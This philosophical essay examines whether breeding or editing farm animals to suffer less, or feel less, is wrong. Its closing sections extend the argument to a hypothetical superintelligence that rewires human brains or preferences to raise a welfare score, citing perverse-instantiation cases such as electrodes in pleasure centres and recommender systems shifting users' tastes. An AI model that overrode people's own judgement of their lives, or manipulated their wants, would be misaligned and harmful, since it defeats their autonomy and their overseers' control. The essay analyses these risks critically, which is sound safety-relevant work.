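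The argument is convincing against the view that integrity is part of what is good for the pig. But the constraint concerns only what is good for a being, and we may have duties that don't depend on that. Most people think it wrong to mock a corpse, but few think so because the mockery is bad for the corpse. A defender of integrity can say something similar about the quasi-chicken. Bovenkerk comes close to this view when she says that many of these objections are about how humans, rather than the animals, experience the modification.

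If the wrong is not done to the animal, a defender of this answer has to explain why that wrong should outweigh suffering that the animal feels. Shriver and McConnachie find it hard to see how an abstract idea about a species could outweigh that suffering.

The constraint also gives very little guidance about which animals to create. Under both the constraint and the preference account, a hen bred without the urge to dust-bathe misses nothing, because dust-bathing could not engage her. The constraint rules out imposing someone else's ideals on an animal but not changing what the animal wants, so a breeder who removes most of a hen's desires can satisfy it by providing very little.

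### A contented altered animal or a miserable ordinary one

In their other argument against integrity, Shriver and McConnachie suppose that we must create either an altered animal whose life is good on balance or an unaltered one whose life is bad on balance. Bovenkerk and her co-authors and Gavrell Ortiz do not say that integrity or dignity always outweighs welfare. But if either has some weight, they would sometimes have to recommend creating the animal with the bad life, which Shriver and McConnachie find unacceptable.

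For example, if the altered pig's welfare is 1, the ordinary pig's is −1, and being unaltered is worth 3, then the ordinary pig scores 2 and the altered pig scores 1. The ordinary pig ranks higher, although its life is worse than no life at all.

One of Shriver and McConnachie's reviewers suggested that integrity might matter only as a tie-breaker between animals with equal welfare. They reply that neither Bovenkerk and her co-authors nor Gavrell Ortiz limit it in this way, and that a tie-breaker could never count against an alteration that improves welfare.

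A defender could do better by counting integrity only among animals whose lives are worth living. The altered pig then ranks above the miserable one, but an ordinary pig with a welfare of 4 can still rank above an altered pig with 5. Integrity would abruptly stop counting at zero welfare, which is awkward, but many people already think the line between a life worth living and one that isn't has special importance, particularly when they decide whether to create that life. Oddly, integrity would then give no reason against altering animals on the worst farms, where ordinary animals may have lives not worth living. It would matter on better farms, where there is less need for the alteration.

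Any view that balances integrity against welfare also needs some way to compare them. *Naturalness and Animal Welfare* discusses a similar proposal, in which natural behaviour and well-being each limit how far we should pursue the other, so blind chickens might be unacceptable even if they fared better. The paper raises the difficulty that someone would have to decide how much unnatural behaviour is too much, which presumably means measuring naturalness on a scale comparable with well-being. Nobody has such a scale, although people often make rough trade-offs between values without one.

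### Blinding a hen and breeding a blind one

A believer in animal rights could avoid these abstractions by saying that the breeder violates the hen's own rights. This is easy to say about a farmer who blinds sighted hens, because he takes away their sight. Clare Palmer uses the non-identity problem to explain why it is much harder to say about a hen that is blind from conception.

In the usual example of the problem, a woman has a temporary illness, and any child she conceives now will probably have a serious disability but a life worth living. If she waits three months, she will probably have a healthy child. Most people think she should wait. But it is hard to say that conceiving now harms the child, because waiting would have produced a different child from a different egg and sperm. Palmer's *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?* applies the same reasoning to pedigree dogs with unavoidable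 health problems. If harming an animal means making it worse off, breeding an unhealthy bulldog does not harm it, because a healthy puppy would have been a different dog. Palmer adds that the feeling that something is wrong with this kind of breeding remains powerful.

She argues that breeding blind hens does not harm them, because an act harms a hen only if it leaves the hen worse off than she would otherwise have been. If the breeder had chosen sighted parents, this hen would not have existed, so his choice did not make her worse off. Nor did he violate her rights, because when he chose the parents there was no hen yet to hold any. As Sandøe and colleagues put it, a believer in rights can object to breeding hens for commercial use at all, but has no special objection to breeding blind ones.

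People who favour disenhancement often say that it would benefit the animals, but Palmer's argument also counts against this claim. If the blind hen could not have existed with sight, her blindness has made her neither worse off nor better off. The argument implies that breeding blind hens benefits none of them, and only replaces one set of hens with another that may suffer less.

How far this reaches depends on what exactly someone does to produce the animal.

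| Act | Would the same animal have existed otherwise? | Can the act harm or benefit her? |
|---|---|---|
| A farmer blinds a sighted hen | Yes | Yes |
| A farmer feeds hens a chemical that blinds the embryos in their eggs | Yes | Yes |
| A laboratory edits an embryo that already exists | Probably | Probably |
| A breeder mates blind birds in place of sighted ones | No | No, on Palmer's argument |

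Gene editing may therefore avoid the non-identity problem more often than breeding does. Monsó and Hintze specify that Wilbur's alteration happens to an embryo that already exists, so he loses something he would have had. It makes no difference that he could not yet feel anything. A drug that a pregnant woman takes harms her child if it leaves the child deaf, even if the embryo could not feel it. Wilbur's descendants are different, because other piglets would have been born if the farmer had bred from another boar. So an edit could harm or benefit Wilbur, but the thousands of pigs that inherit it would be neither better nor worse off.

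It seems strange that whether blind hens have been harmed should depend on how they became blind. A farmer would see no difference between a flock bred from blind parents and one blinded by a chemical in the egg. Philosophers have suggested several ways to avoid this result, but none clearly helps opponents of disenhancement.

One answer is that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody in particular. The woman should wait because the world will then contain a child with a better life. For hens, this implies that we should create whichever hens would fare best in the conditions they will actually live in, which is the welfare-only argument for altering them if the alteration works. This view is hard to reconcile with theories of rights, which are about what we owe to particular beings.

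Another view is that an act harms an animal if it puts her in a bad state, whatever the alternative. On this view, a breeder harms a hen if her inherited blindness leaves her hungry or frightened. But a breeder who produces a sighted hen for a shed where her flockmates will peck her to death also puts her in a bad state, arguably a worse one.

Palmer's argument applies fully only when the animal's life is worth living. If life in an intensive shed is worse than no life, a breeder may wrong every animal created for it. This is a serious objection to creating ordinary hens for such a shed, but it would be a weaker objection to creating altered hens if the alteration made their lives worth living.

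### Henschke's search for the reason behind disenhancement

Breeding a blind hen might be wrong because of people's reasons for doing it, even if it leaves no hen worse off. The philosopher Adam Henschke argued for this view in 2012. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* (Schultz-Bergin 2014) sets out the argument in detail but rejects its conclusion.

Henschke starts from Christine Korsgaard's view that we can make sense of an action only by knowing the reason for it, and that we have to look at the circumstances to find that reason. For example, Jack travels hundreds of kilometres to Chicago, where he visits his mother and buys some paperclips. Either could be a reason to go, but only the visit makes sense of such a long journey. For disenhancement, the relevant circumstances are those of industrial farming, where companies aim to make money. Henschke therefore concludes that a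 company would commission altered animals to produce or earn more while reducing criticism. He attributes the same reason to the people who work on the project.

He also argues that reducing suffering cannot count in favour of disenhancement, because there are better ways to reduce it, such as ending industrial farming or paying for clean water. He concludes that disenhancement is neither morally nor pragmatically justified.

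Schultz-Bergin accepts, for the sake of argument, what Henschke says about the company, but denies that it explains why any particular person takes part. A scientist might work for a meat company because she thinks that is her best chance to reduce animals' suffering. Schultz-Bergin gives the example of Temple Grandin, who has worked with the industry on welfare reforms and presumably isn't guided by its profits. The company's limits on such a scientist's work explain why she studies pigs and not dogs, but not why she chose to alter pigs when she could have made their pens more interesting. She also has no power to end industrial farming, so the fact that ending it would be better is no objection to her choice.

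This reply seems right about individual scientists. Henschke's argument also has a simpler problem, which is that a hornless calf escapes the hot iron whatever the company's motives were. A bad motive may make the company blameworthy, but it doesn't wrong the calf.

Schultz-Bergin then offers two explanations of why people still feel that disenhancement is wrong. The first uses a distinction from political philosophy between ideal theory, which describes how a just society would be arranged, and non-ideal theory, which addresses what to do in the society we have. Defenders of disenhancement compare it with today's farming, while people who feel it is wrong may be comparing it with a world that has no industrial farming. If so, the arguments and the intuitions do not conflict, because they concern different questions.

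That probably explains some of the feeling, but not all of it. The people who told Thompson that blind chickens were horrendous presumably included many who bought eggs from crowded sheds. Those sheds also fall short of an ideal world, yet they rarely provoke the same horror.

The second explanation may do better here. Schultz-Bergin draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that we value things in different ways, and that some things, above all people, should be respected rather than treated as commodities. Disenhancement may disturb people because it takes the commercial way of valuing animals to its logical extreme. Keeping a hen in a cage already treats her as a unit of production, but breeding her to be blind so that she suits the housing makes this hard to ignore. However, this objection is to how the industry values hens, so it applies equally to sighted hens in cages.

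## Objections to those who alter animals and the farms they serve

If Palmer is right, a breeder can fill a shed with blind hens without wronging any of them. Some critics object instead to the attitudes of the people who alter animals, or to the system of farming that makes the alteration seem worthwhile.

### Arrogance, coldness and venality

In 2008, Thompson considered the objection that someone who would blind a whole flock to make it easier to keep might be arrogant about human power over animals, cold towards them, and guilty of "calculating venality", a willingness to do whatever pays. A person can have these faults without making any particular hen worse off, so the non-identity problem does not arise.

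*Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* (Murphy and Kabasenche, 2018) reports that neither Thompson nor Palmer accepted the argument. Palmer found it hard to see what would be wrong with the character of people who alter animals. Shriver, for example, may be mistaken, but he doesn't seem cold or venal. He was a long-time vegetarian when he proposed livestock that do not mind pain, and he told Callaway (2009), in *Pain-free animals could take suffering out of farming*, that he would happily drop the idea if someone proved that society was about to give up factory farming.

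Murphy and Kabasenche think the argument works better against the industry. They ask only that its motives be reasonably consistent, not purely altruistic. In their view, a company that improves welfare only when doing so doesn't reduce output or efficiency is not mainly concerned with welfare. They think animal agriculture's motives are inconsistent because it could do many other things for its animals and doesn't. Friends of the Earth Europe (2026), in a joint letter with other groups opposing looser EU rules, made the related criticism that most uses of new gene-editing techniques in farm animals serve productivity, directly or indirectly.

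This test is fair because it judges companies by what they do and doesn't require guessing what a scientist feels. If a company fails, nobody should take its word that an edit helps the animals. But the edit might still help them, and independent tests could show whether it does.

### The parallel with lobotomy

Murphy and Kabasenche argue mainly by comparing disenhancement with things doctors have done to people. Surgeons in the United States lobotomised about 60,000 psychiatric patients between 1936 and 1956. They aimed to relieve distress by reducing the patients' capacity to think and feel. Some patients could no longer live independently, and the worst affected hardly responded to anything.

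Murphy and Kabasenche doubt that the lack of informed consent explains why people now condemn lobotomy, since many of the patients were probably too ill to consent to any treatment. They note that men outnumbered women in state hospitals, but women made up 60 per cent of those lobotomised, and 17 of the first 20 patients chosen by Walter Freeman, who brought the operation to the United States. Psychiatrists believed that a woman could return to housework after the operation more easily than a man could return to a career. So the operation may have relieved some patients, but it also made them easier for other people to manage.

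Their other case is Ashley X, a severely disabled girl who showed signs of very early puberty in 2004. At her parents' request, doctors removed her womb and breast buds and gave her oestrogen to limit her growth, partly so that carers could still lift her. Defenders argued, much as Shriver does about pigs, that this was the best choice in a world that would not change in time to help her. Murphy and Kabasenche accept that it is unclear whether Ashley could wait. They think the question is less open for livestock, because the industry would plan the alteration in advance and use it on a huge scale.

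The parallel with lobotomy, as an objection to disenhancement in principle, has the same weakness as Herstein's comparison with lobotomised children, because lobotomy destroys far more than distress. It works better as a warning about who decides whether a treatment has worked. Doctors overrated an operation that made patients easier to manage, and farmers have the same incentive to overrate a change that makes animals quieter.

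Breeders who want calmer cattle already have to rely on measures such as how fast an animal leaves the crush, the narrow frame that holds it still for handling. A slow animal might be calm, or it might be slow for some other reason. Murphy and Kabasenche worry particularly about "stoic" animals, which feel as much fear or pain as before but no longer show it, so anyone judging by behaviour would count them as a success.

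### Domination and care

Murphy and Kabasenche also draw on the ecofeminist philosopher Karen Warren, who described a "logic of domination" common to the treatment of women and of nature. This logic ranks some beings above others, associates the lower group with less valued qualities (such as body rather than mind), and treats superiority as a justification for control. Murphy and Kabasenche find the same pattern in disenhancement. They compare it to "benevolent sexism", in which an apparently kind act can help keep someone subordinate, as when a man always pays the bill because he believes that women should depend on men.

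Ordinary caged hens can't leave either, so altering hens does not trap them any further. If alteration helps keep hens in cages, it does so by making people less willing to change the farms. Sandøe and colleagues' argument depends on this effect, which nobody has measured.

Murphy and Kabasenche also argue that disenhancement would damage the relationship between farmers and their animals. They cite research in which dairy cows gave more milk when the people working with them scored higher on empathy and job satisfaction, and less when those people had a low opinion of cows. If farmers come to believe that their animals feel little, they may care for them less well. But the causation could also run the other way, since people may like cows better when the cows are doing well. And a worker in charge of thousands of hens has little relationship with any of them to begin with. Murphy and Kabasenche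 concede much of this, but reply that we should at least not make such relationships harder to form.

They conclude with a dilemma. If the basic problem on farms is suffering, there is no reason to stop altering animals until they cannot experience anything, like Comstock's bird. If the basic problem is oppression, disenhancement treats only one of its effects. The dilemma is a difficulty for anyone who thinks only suffering matters, because on that view a lump of living tissue is as good as a perfectly happy hen. It isn't a problem for someone who thinks pleasure matters too, since the tissue feels none. It also doesn't show that breeding hornless cattle commits anyone to going further, because a breeder who wants to spare calves the operation to remove their horns has achieved that once calves are born without them.

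### Whether the problem exists only because people exploit animals

Arianna Ferrari, whose work on human cases Murphy and Kabasenche follow, made a more sweeping objection in 2012. Thompson and Palmer had presented disenhancement as a philosophical puzzle, because the arguments seem to support it despite strong intuitions against it. Ferrari, who rejects all exploitation of animals, replied that the puzzle arises only for people who take exploitation for granted. Removing an animal's abilities can seem to improve its welfare only where the animal has no basic rights and its whole existence depends on people who use it. She also wanted philosophers to consider how the research harms the animals, and to assess particular alterations separately, because they raise different ethical problems.

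The *New Scientist* editorial *Pain-free Animals Would Not Be Guilt-free* similarly argued that ending factory farming would also end the problem of pain-free animals.

Both are right that few people would consider blinding a hen if nobody kept hens in crowded sheds. But many moral questions arise only because someone is doing wrong. Parents have to decide whether to pay a ransom only because someone kidnapped their child, and they still have to decide.

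The puzzle also arises without exploitation. Reducing Suffering (2009), a blog that welcomed Shriver's proposal, considered extending it to wild animals. The writer thought an animal without pain might not survive in the wild, and suggested replacing pain and pleasure with greater and lesser degrees of pleasure, which would be much harder to engineer. People can disagree about whether altering a wild mouse would be kind or wrong, even though nobody farms it.

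### Judging by a just world or by the farms that will exist

Schultz-Bergin used the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory to explain why people disagree about disenhancement. Hiekel and Ach (2025), in *Genome Editing for Farm Animal Welfare in a Non-Ideal World*, use it to decide which edits to accept.

Their ideal is Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, under which nearly all of today's livestock farming is wrong. They don't expect people to adopt the principle soon. World meat production rose by 51 per cent between 2001 and 2021, and poultry production by 94 per cent. So they defend "pragmatic reformism", a term from the philosopher Richard Haynes. A pragmatic reformer supports improvements that fall short of the ideal but still regards the result as wrong, unlike someone who thinks reformed farms are good enough.

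They adapt three tests from Rawls. A reform must be politically possible, likely to move society towards the ideal, and morally tolerable. The third test is weaker than Rawls's requirement that a reform be morally permissible, because people can tolerate something they still think is wrong.

They apply the tests assuming that researchers can do the work acceptably and that editing is safe enough, though they say neither is true at present. They then ask whether the edited animals would fare better than their parents' generation. Featherless chickens, which breeders developed to cope with heat, fail this test because they are badly exposed to cold, rain, sunlight and injury. Disease resistance does well on it. Hornless cattle are tolerable as the least bad option if farmers are going to remove horns anyway and if lacking horns does not itself make cows worse off.

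Hiekel and Ach are more doubtful about editing pigs to avoid castration. Farmers castrate male piglets to prevent boar taint, an unpleasant smell and taste in the meat. One project avoided the taint by producing pigs that were genetically male but had female bodies, and nobody knows how this affects their welfare. Hiekel and Ach would prefer farmers to manage uncastrated males differently, or at least anaesthetise piglets before castration.

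They give no verdict on pigs that do not mind pain, but one of their reasons for favouring disease resistance suggests they might object. They point out that resistant animals would go on benefiting if farming improved. A pig that cannot catch PRRS is better off both in a crowded shed and in a field. A pig that does not mind pain is better off mainly where something is going to hurt her, and on a good farm she might be worse off, because she would be slower to learn what to avoid. Similarly, a blind hen benefits only if her flockmates are dangerous. These animals would have to be replaced as conditions improved, so they fit badly into a plan for moving to better farms.

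Hiekel and Ach accept edited livestock only for a transitional period, and only if everyone responsible seriously intends to reform farming and work towards keeping no animals, or at least killing none. Few breeding companies could honestly claim to intend this, so the condition, read strictly, would forbid almost every edit that anyone is likely to sell, including the disease resistance Hiekel and Ach favour. The condition makes more sense as a demand on governments, which could approve an edit and tighten housing rules at the same time.

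Participants in a British public dialogue reached a similar position. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, they opposed genome editing that served only producers, and came to ask whether the technology would bring farming closer to what it should be or further from it.

Whether it is reasonable to treat intensive farming as a given depends on who is deciding. Schultz-Bergin's scientist can reasonably do so because he cannot end it. A large meat company or a national government has much more control, and when it says that intensive farming will continue, it is partly predicting its own decisions. If a man beats his dog every night, a neighbour who has tried everything else might be right to slip the dog a painkiller. The man can't justify drugging the dog by saying he will beat it anyway, because he could stop. Shriver's argument is much like the neighbour's, and it is less persuasive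 when the people who run the farms use it.

### Making a wrong painless so that it can continue

The blog post *Behind the vail of (lots of) ignorance, would you rather squished chickens be painless?* offers a more disturbing comparison, which it credits to Robert Wiblin. If we could anaesthetise children so that they felt no immediate pain while someone abused them, we obviously shouldn't do it and let the abuse go on. The comparison suggests that making an animal insensitive to the harm we do is not an adequate response to that harm either.

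The comparison with an abused child does show that pain is not the only thing that can make an act wrong. Most people would think the abuse monstrous even if the child felt nothing and never found out. If animals also have a claim not to be used, as believers in animal rights think, painless farming would still violate it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post *Anaesthe-steak™*, which broadly supports Shriver, denies that animals have this further claim and argues that treatment which would ordinarily hurt an animal is not wrong if the animal truly feels no distress. The comparison cannot settle whether animals have such a claim, because nobody doubts that children have claims beyond freedom from pain.

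If the comparison were a good argument against reducing the pain, it would also count against painkillers. A vet who gives a piglet a local anaesthetic before castration makes a wrong less painful so that it can continue, and so does a researcher who gives a mouse a painkiller during an experiment it never agreed to. Hardly anyone thinks these animals would be better off without the drugs. *No Pain, No Gain?*, a defence of altering research animals to suffer less, compares such alterations to painkillers. It notes that European law requires researchers to limit the harm they cause, but permits pain when relieving it would spoil an experiment. Someone who accepts painkillers for laboratory animals needs a separate reason to reject an alteration that serves the same purpose.

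Several considerations can justify treating a genetic edit differently from a painkiller injection. A painkiller wears off, while an inherited alteration stays with the animal and its offspring and may remove other abilities. *The 3Rs principles and genetic pain disenhancement* argues that an animal's abilities, flourishing, death and use as an instrument matter ethically, as well as its pain. The 3Rs are the replacement, reduction and refinement of animal experiments, which the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959. None of these considerations depends on the idea that making a wrong painless is bad.

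The comparison with abuse also misleads because it implies that we could stop the abuse but are choosing to anaesthetise the child instead, which would be appalling. If someone really could not stop the abuse, anaesthetising the child would be merciful, unless it made further abuse more likely. So the comparison is a good objection only to people who can end intensive farming but would rather alter the animals.

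A commenter on the Oxford post asked about a quick, painless operation that made people enjoy being slaves. The author replied that the slaves would still have an interest in running their own lives, which slavery would frustrate even if they were happy. Pain-free livestock, he said, would be a Pareto improvement, with some better off and nobody worse off. That claim is too simple, because on Palmer's argument pigs bred in place of ordinary ones are no better off, and a pig edited as an embryo is better off only if she gains more than she loses.

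The *New Scientist* editorial describes a Douglas Adams novel in which a cow-like animal wants to be eaten and recommends cuts of its own meat to diners. The animal gets what it wants, but the character Arthur Dent is still horrified. One explanation is that the people who benefit from the animal's wishes also gave it those wishes, so its consent is not evidence that the meal is acceptable.

### What people think of pain-free animals

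Renee Gardner and Alan Goldberg, a Johns Hopkins University researcher, surveyed people online about using pain-free animals in research. Callaway reports little support, even among scientists who experiment on animals, but doesn't give percentages or the number of respondents. Nabaum (2009) writes in *Are pain-free animals ethical?*, a caption to an illustration for *Johns Hopkins Magazine*, that most respondents thought nobody should create such animals. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, vegetarians and members of the animal protection community were strongly opposed.

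The scientists' answers are hard to interpret, because a mouse that feels no pain might be useless for many experiments. The vegetarians' answers are more surprising, since vegetarians presumably care more than most people about animals' pain. Wiblin suggested that they object to using animals as well as to hurting them. Similarly, Marc Bekoff, an expert on animal behaviour, told Callaway that even if animals feel nothing, the fact that they are alive is a reason not to use them in ways that kill them.

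The blog post that quotes Wiblin offers a less flattering explanation. The writer had noticed that vegetarians agreed in opposing pain-free meat but gave very different reasons. The post suggests that people who have made sacrifices for a cause may come to value the sacrifice itself and resent a solution that spares others from making it. If this were the main reason, vegetarians should also dislike meat grown from cells, which would let other people keep eating meat without farming animals. The best recent evidence, from a small study, suggests that they don't.

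Borgdorf, Delanoue and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes towards Genome Editing in Farmed Animals*, held eight focus groups with 70 people in total, one urban and one rural group in each of Germany, the Netherlands, France and Slovenia. According to Faunalytics' *What The Public Thinks About Genome Editing In Farmed Animals*, the researchers explained genome editing, asked participants to rank four kinds of breeding goal, and showed them three possible futures, including one in which editing made farming more intensive and left welfare problems unsolved. People who did not eat everything were more accepting of cultivated meat than those who did, the opposite of what the sacrifice explanation predicts.

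Without prompting from the researchers, participants brought up animals that cannot feel pain, and most rejected the idea. They found it uncomfortable or even frightening, and many thought people would treat such animals worse. Some called genome editing a "technological fix" that could delay deeper reform, although others said it might be the most practical option for now. *Imagined futures for livestock gene editing* (Middelveld et al., 2022) had already found the "technological fix" to be one of five recurring themes in five Dutch focus groups.

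Focus groups can show which concerns people raise and how they talk about them, but they are a poor measure of how common a view is, because the groups are small and participants influence one another. The differences Borgdorf and colleagues found between countries are therefore only suggestive. Participants brought up pain-free animals unprompted, which shows that the idea occurs easily to people who have been thinking about gene editing, but the discussion had already led them to think about what could go wrong.

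Several participants held to objections they could not explain, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. The online essay *Wirehead your Chickens* suggests that people may reject for chickens whatever they would not accept for themselves. If so, the reaction may be a sound judgement about humans that people mistakenly apply to hens, or a sound judgement about both that they find hard to put into words. A survey can't show which is true, and Borgdorf and colleagues advise researchers to examine feelings of disgust more closely rather than simply answer them with arguments about harm.

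People are more willing to accept edits that replace a painful operation. In a Brazilian survey, *Is gene editing an acceptable alternative to castration in pigs?*, just over half of participants found it acceptable to edit male pigs to prevent boar taint instead of castrating them. Supporters mostly cited animal welfare, and many wanted assurances about unforeseen harm. Opponents mostly objected to genetic modification itself or to the loss of naturalness.

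This evidence bears on Shriver's fifth premise and on Hiekel and Ach's requirement that a reform be politically possible, though it doesn't show whether altering animals is wrong. Like the earlier surveys, it suggests that pain-free pigs would be much harder to sell to the public than milder edits. Callaway reports that Goldberg himself thought public attitudes might rule out pain-free livestock. But people's answers to researchers are an imperfect guide to what they will buy.

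## How an AI with a welfare goal could come to redesign humans

Farmers and breeders have changed hens' beaks and tempers mainly because they want eggs. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at almost every task, might have no use for people and still alter them to make their lives go better. It could come to do this in four steps.

1. The AI gives human welfare some weight among its goals.
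2. It measures welfare by its own criterion, which may differ from the way people judge their own lives.
3. It can change people's bodies and brains as well as their conditions.
4. It makes whichever change produces the most measured welfare for the resources it spends.

If changing people takes fewer resources than changing their conditions, the AI changes the people. It can do this without being hostile or making a mistake by its own standards. The reasoning resembles Shriver's argument about pigs and depends just as heavily on facts, though here the facts are about a machine nobody has built.

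### From a welfare goal to altered people

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) described a very similar case in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In one of their examples, a machine's goal is to satisfy human desires as fully as possible. They argued that it could probably do better by rewiring people to be completely satisfied lying quietly on the ground than by building and running a utopia that catered to everyone's present wishes.

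Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why an AI meant to satisfy people's preferences might rewrite them. First, a person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no world could satisfy all of them. If a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, he will want a different drink whichever one he gets. Second, people's preferences conflict, as when two candidates both want to win the same election. Rewriting the preferences removes both problems. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned against an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

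These reasons matter because even if a superintelligence were rich enough to pay for the better barn, it could not make both candidates win. The argument applies only to an AI that tries to maximize welfare, though. An AI that stopped once people were doing well could tolerate a few disappointed candidates.

The second step needs explaining, since the AI's makers would presumably want it to judge welfare as people do. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to find a utility function for it, a rule that scores every possible outcome. If the rule leaves out something people care about, the AI has no reason to protect it. Developers today mostly shape their systems with examples and feedback instead of writing such a rule by hand. That may capture more of what people care about, but it makes the resulting standard harder to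 inspect.

Much simpler machines already apply someone else's standard of how a life should go. Jones (2026), in *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, describes home sensors that track older people's movements, detect falls and trigger interventions, and notes that such systems also define what counts as normal and healthy. His team at Swansea University worked with older people to design a different system, which showed them their own data as heatmaps and stories and let them decide what it meant. The sensors don't alter anyone, but they show how easily a well-meaning benefactor's standard can replace a person's own.

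The third step is a guess about technology. Muehlhauser and Helm mention drugs, neurosurgery and nanotechnology. *Are we the Wolves now?*, a forum post, describes a slower start in which an AI encourages people with the traits it favours to have children together, and later uses gene editing and artificial wombs. Its writer is mostly concerned with what an AI might want from people, such as obedience, but also thinks an AI might breed people to feel less stress and fear, and asks whether such people could still question their situation.

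### Producing the feeling directly

In the earlier example, a hen had a need of strength 10, the barn met it to degree 4, and the choice was between weakening the need and improving the barn. Suppose a person's need for company also has strength 10 and is met to degree 4. An AI with enough skill would have a third option, acting on the person's brain so that they feel satisfied whatever their need or conditions.

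Suppose this costs 2 and produces satisfaction of 20 with no suffering. The need and the conditions limit ordinary satisfaction, but not this kind. The table gives each option's score (satisfaction minus suffering) under three criteria.

| | Cost | Counting only the final feeling | Counting only needs that are really met or unmet | Judging by the need the person started with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
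| Leave things as they are | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Weaken the need | 1 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Improve the conditions | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Produce the feeling directly | 2 | 20 | −2 | −2 |

An AI that records only the final feeling prefers the third option whatever its budget, because producing the feeling gains nearly twice as much per person as improving the conditions, at a third of the cost. With the hens, counting satisfaction at least made the better barn the best outcome for anyone who could afford it, but that protection is gone here. The AI could in principle reach 20 by strengthening the need and improving the conditions to match, but it would pay far more for the same score.

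The score also no longer depends on the conditions. If the AI let them fall from 4 to 1, the person would feel just as good and the AI would save money. A farmer eventually stops crowding his hens further because they lay fewer eggs, but the AI could keep worsening conditions until they threatened the person's life.

How much the AI cares makes little difference once it can produce the feeling directly. Suppose it multiplies the final-feeling score by a weight, *w*, and subtracts the cost. If it could only weaken the need or improve the conditions, it would do nothing when *w* was below 1/6, alter people to weaken the need when *w* was between 1/6 and 5/6, and improve the conditions when *w* was higher. If it could also produce the feeling directly, it would do so at every weight above 1/11. The costs are invented, but with these scores an AI that cared enough would always produce the feeling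 directly, whatever the cost.

The other two criteria rule out more. If satisfaction counts only when it comes from a need that is really met, the third option achieves nothing, but the AI can still weaken the need. Muehlhauser and Helm's desire-satisfying machine falls under this criterion, because they specify that a desire is satisfied only if the thing desired actually happens. The machine can still rewire a man to want nothing except to lie on the ground, and he really does get what he wants. Only the last criterion, which judges every outcome by the need the person had before the AI acted, leaves better conditions as the only improvement.

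Muehlhauser and Helm also describe a machine that would take the third option. According to research they cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that small regions of the brain add to sensations, not a sensation itself. A machine that maximised pleasure could add as much gloss as possible to everything people feel, or rebuild their brains to add it to one experience that is easy to supply. They think a machine that only minimised suffering would find a way to kill everyone painlessly. Comstock's non-conscious bird would similarly prevent suffering by leaving no conscious animal to suffer.

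### What AI writers have predicted

Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to his book, describes it as an AI doing what people asked in a destructive way they did not foresee. The website of IEET, a technology ethics institute, gives some of his examples. An AI whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their faces into a smile. If its programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. An AI whose goal is to make people happy puts electrodes in their pleasure centres and keeps them in a permanent "bliss loop".

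In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI aims to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can please him only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Once it is capable enough, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centers of his brain. If an AI gains this kind of ability late, its good record before then is weak evidence of what it will do afterwards.

One can fairly object that no sensible programmer would give a powerful machine the goal "make us smile". Bostrom's examples better illustrate why a bad criterion is hard to patch, since each patch blocks one route and leaves another open. They don't show how likely a developer is to end up with a criterion that is nearly right, or how bad the result would be.

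Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare people with farm animals in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page in the supplement, describes an AI that values a kind of symmetry that humans happen to have. Such an AI would still have no reason to leave today's people alone. It could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer "improved" humans, and keep them in the cheapest housing. They point out that farmers did much the same to chickens, which they bred to lay faster and to grow breasts so large that some birds cannot walk.

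The chickens did badly because farmers wanted eggs and meat, and Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that an AI that specifically cared about our welfare would be a separate case. They also credit the pressure for kinder farms to people who care directly about chickens. Using the chickens as a warning about a benevolent AI therefore takes a further argument, such as the four steps above.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too, because its other preferences would affect how it preserved them. They compare it with people who love nature but would, if they could, remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause agony. An AI might also let humanity develop but nudge it towards the AI's own tastes. They offer these as examples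 of how things could go wrong if an AI cared about us a little. They expect, however, that an AI would not come to care about us in any such way, which makes redesign a minor worry next to extinction.

Yudkowsky's earlier story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is about benefactors who really do care. In it, a human ship meets two alien species. One eats its own infants. The other, the Super Happy People, wants to eliminate suffering and proposes altering human minds to do it. In one ending the humans cannot prevent the change. In the other, some of the crew cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity by destroying a star system with 15 billion people in it.

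Yudkowsky wrote *Three Worlds Collide* to illustrate points about the nature of morality, and the story is not evidence of what an AI would do. But the Super Happy People clearly illustrate the second step, because they sincerely care about humans and pain is simply bad by their criterion. Not all readers thought the change would be a disaster. One wrote that being modified didn't seem bad enough to justify killing 15 billion people. Another, commenting on the chapter *Three Worlds Decide*, doubted that anyone could take away people's ability to feel pain without changing them in other ways. The learning problems of mice without P311 slightly support this doubt.

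### Experiments with software that changes what people want

No machine has rewired anyone's brain to raise a welfare score, but researchers have studied a milder version of the problem in software that influences people through what it shows or tells them.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues, examines the programs that choose which videos or articles a user sees next. A system trained to keep people engaged over a long period can do so by finding what they like or by shifting their tastes towards things that are easier to supply, which is the choice between *c* and *n* again. In simulations, Carroll and colleagues trained a model to predict how a recommender would change its users' tastes, then penalised the recommender for moving those tastes too far from where they would have gone anyway. The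 penalised systems avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged.

The study used simulated users, so it shows that the incentive exists and that designers can reduce it, but not how strongly real services act on it. The remedy also requires knowing how people's tastes would have developed without the system, which is much harder to work out for those who have used such systems since childhood.

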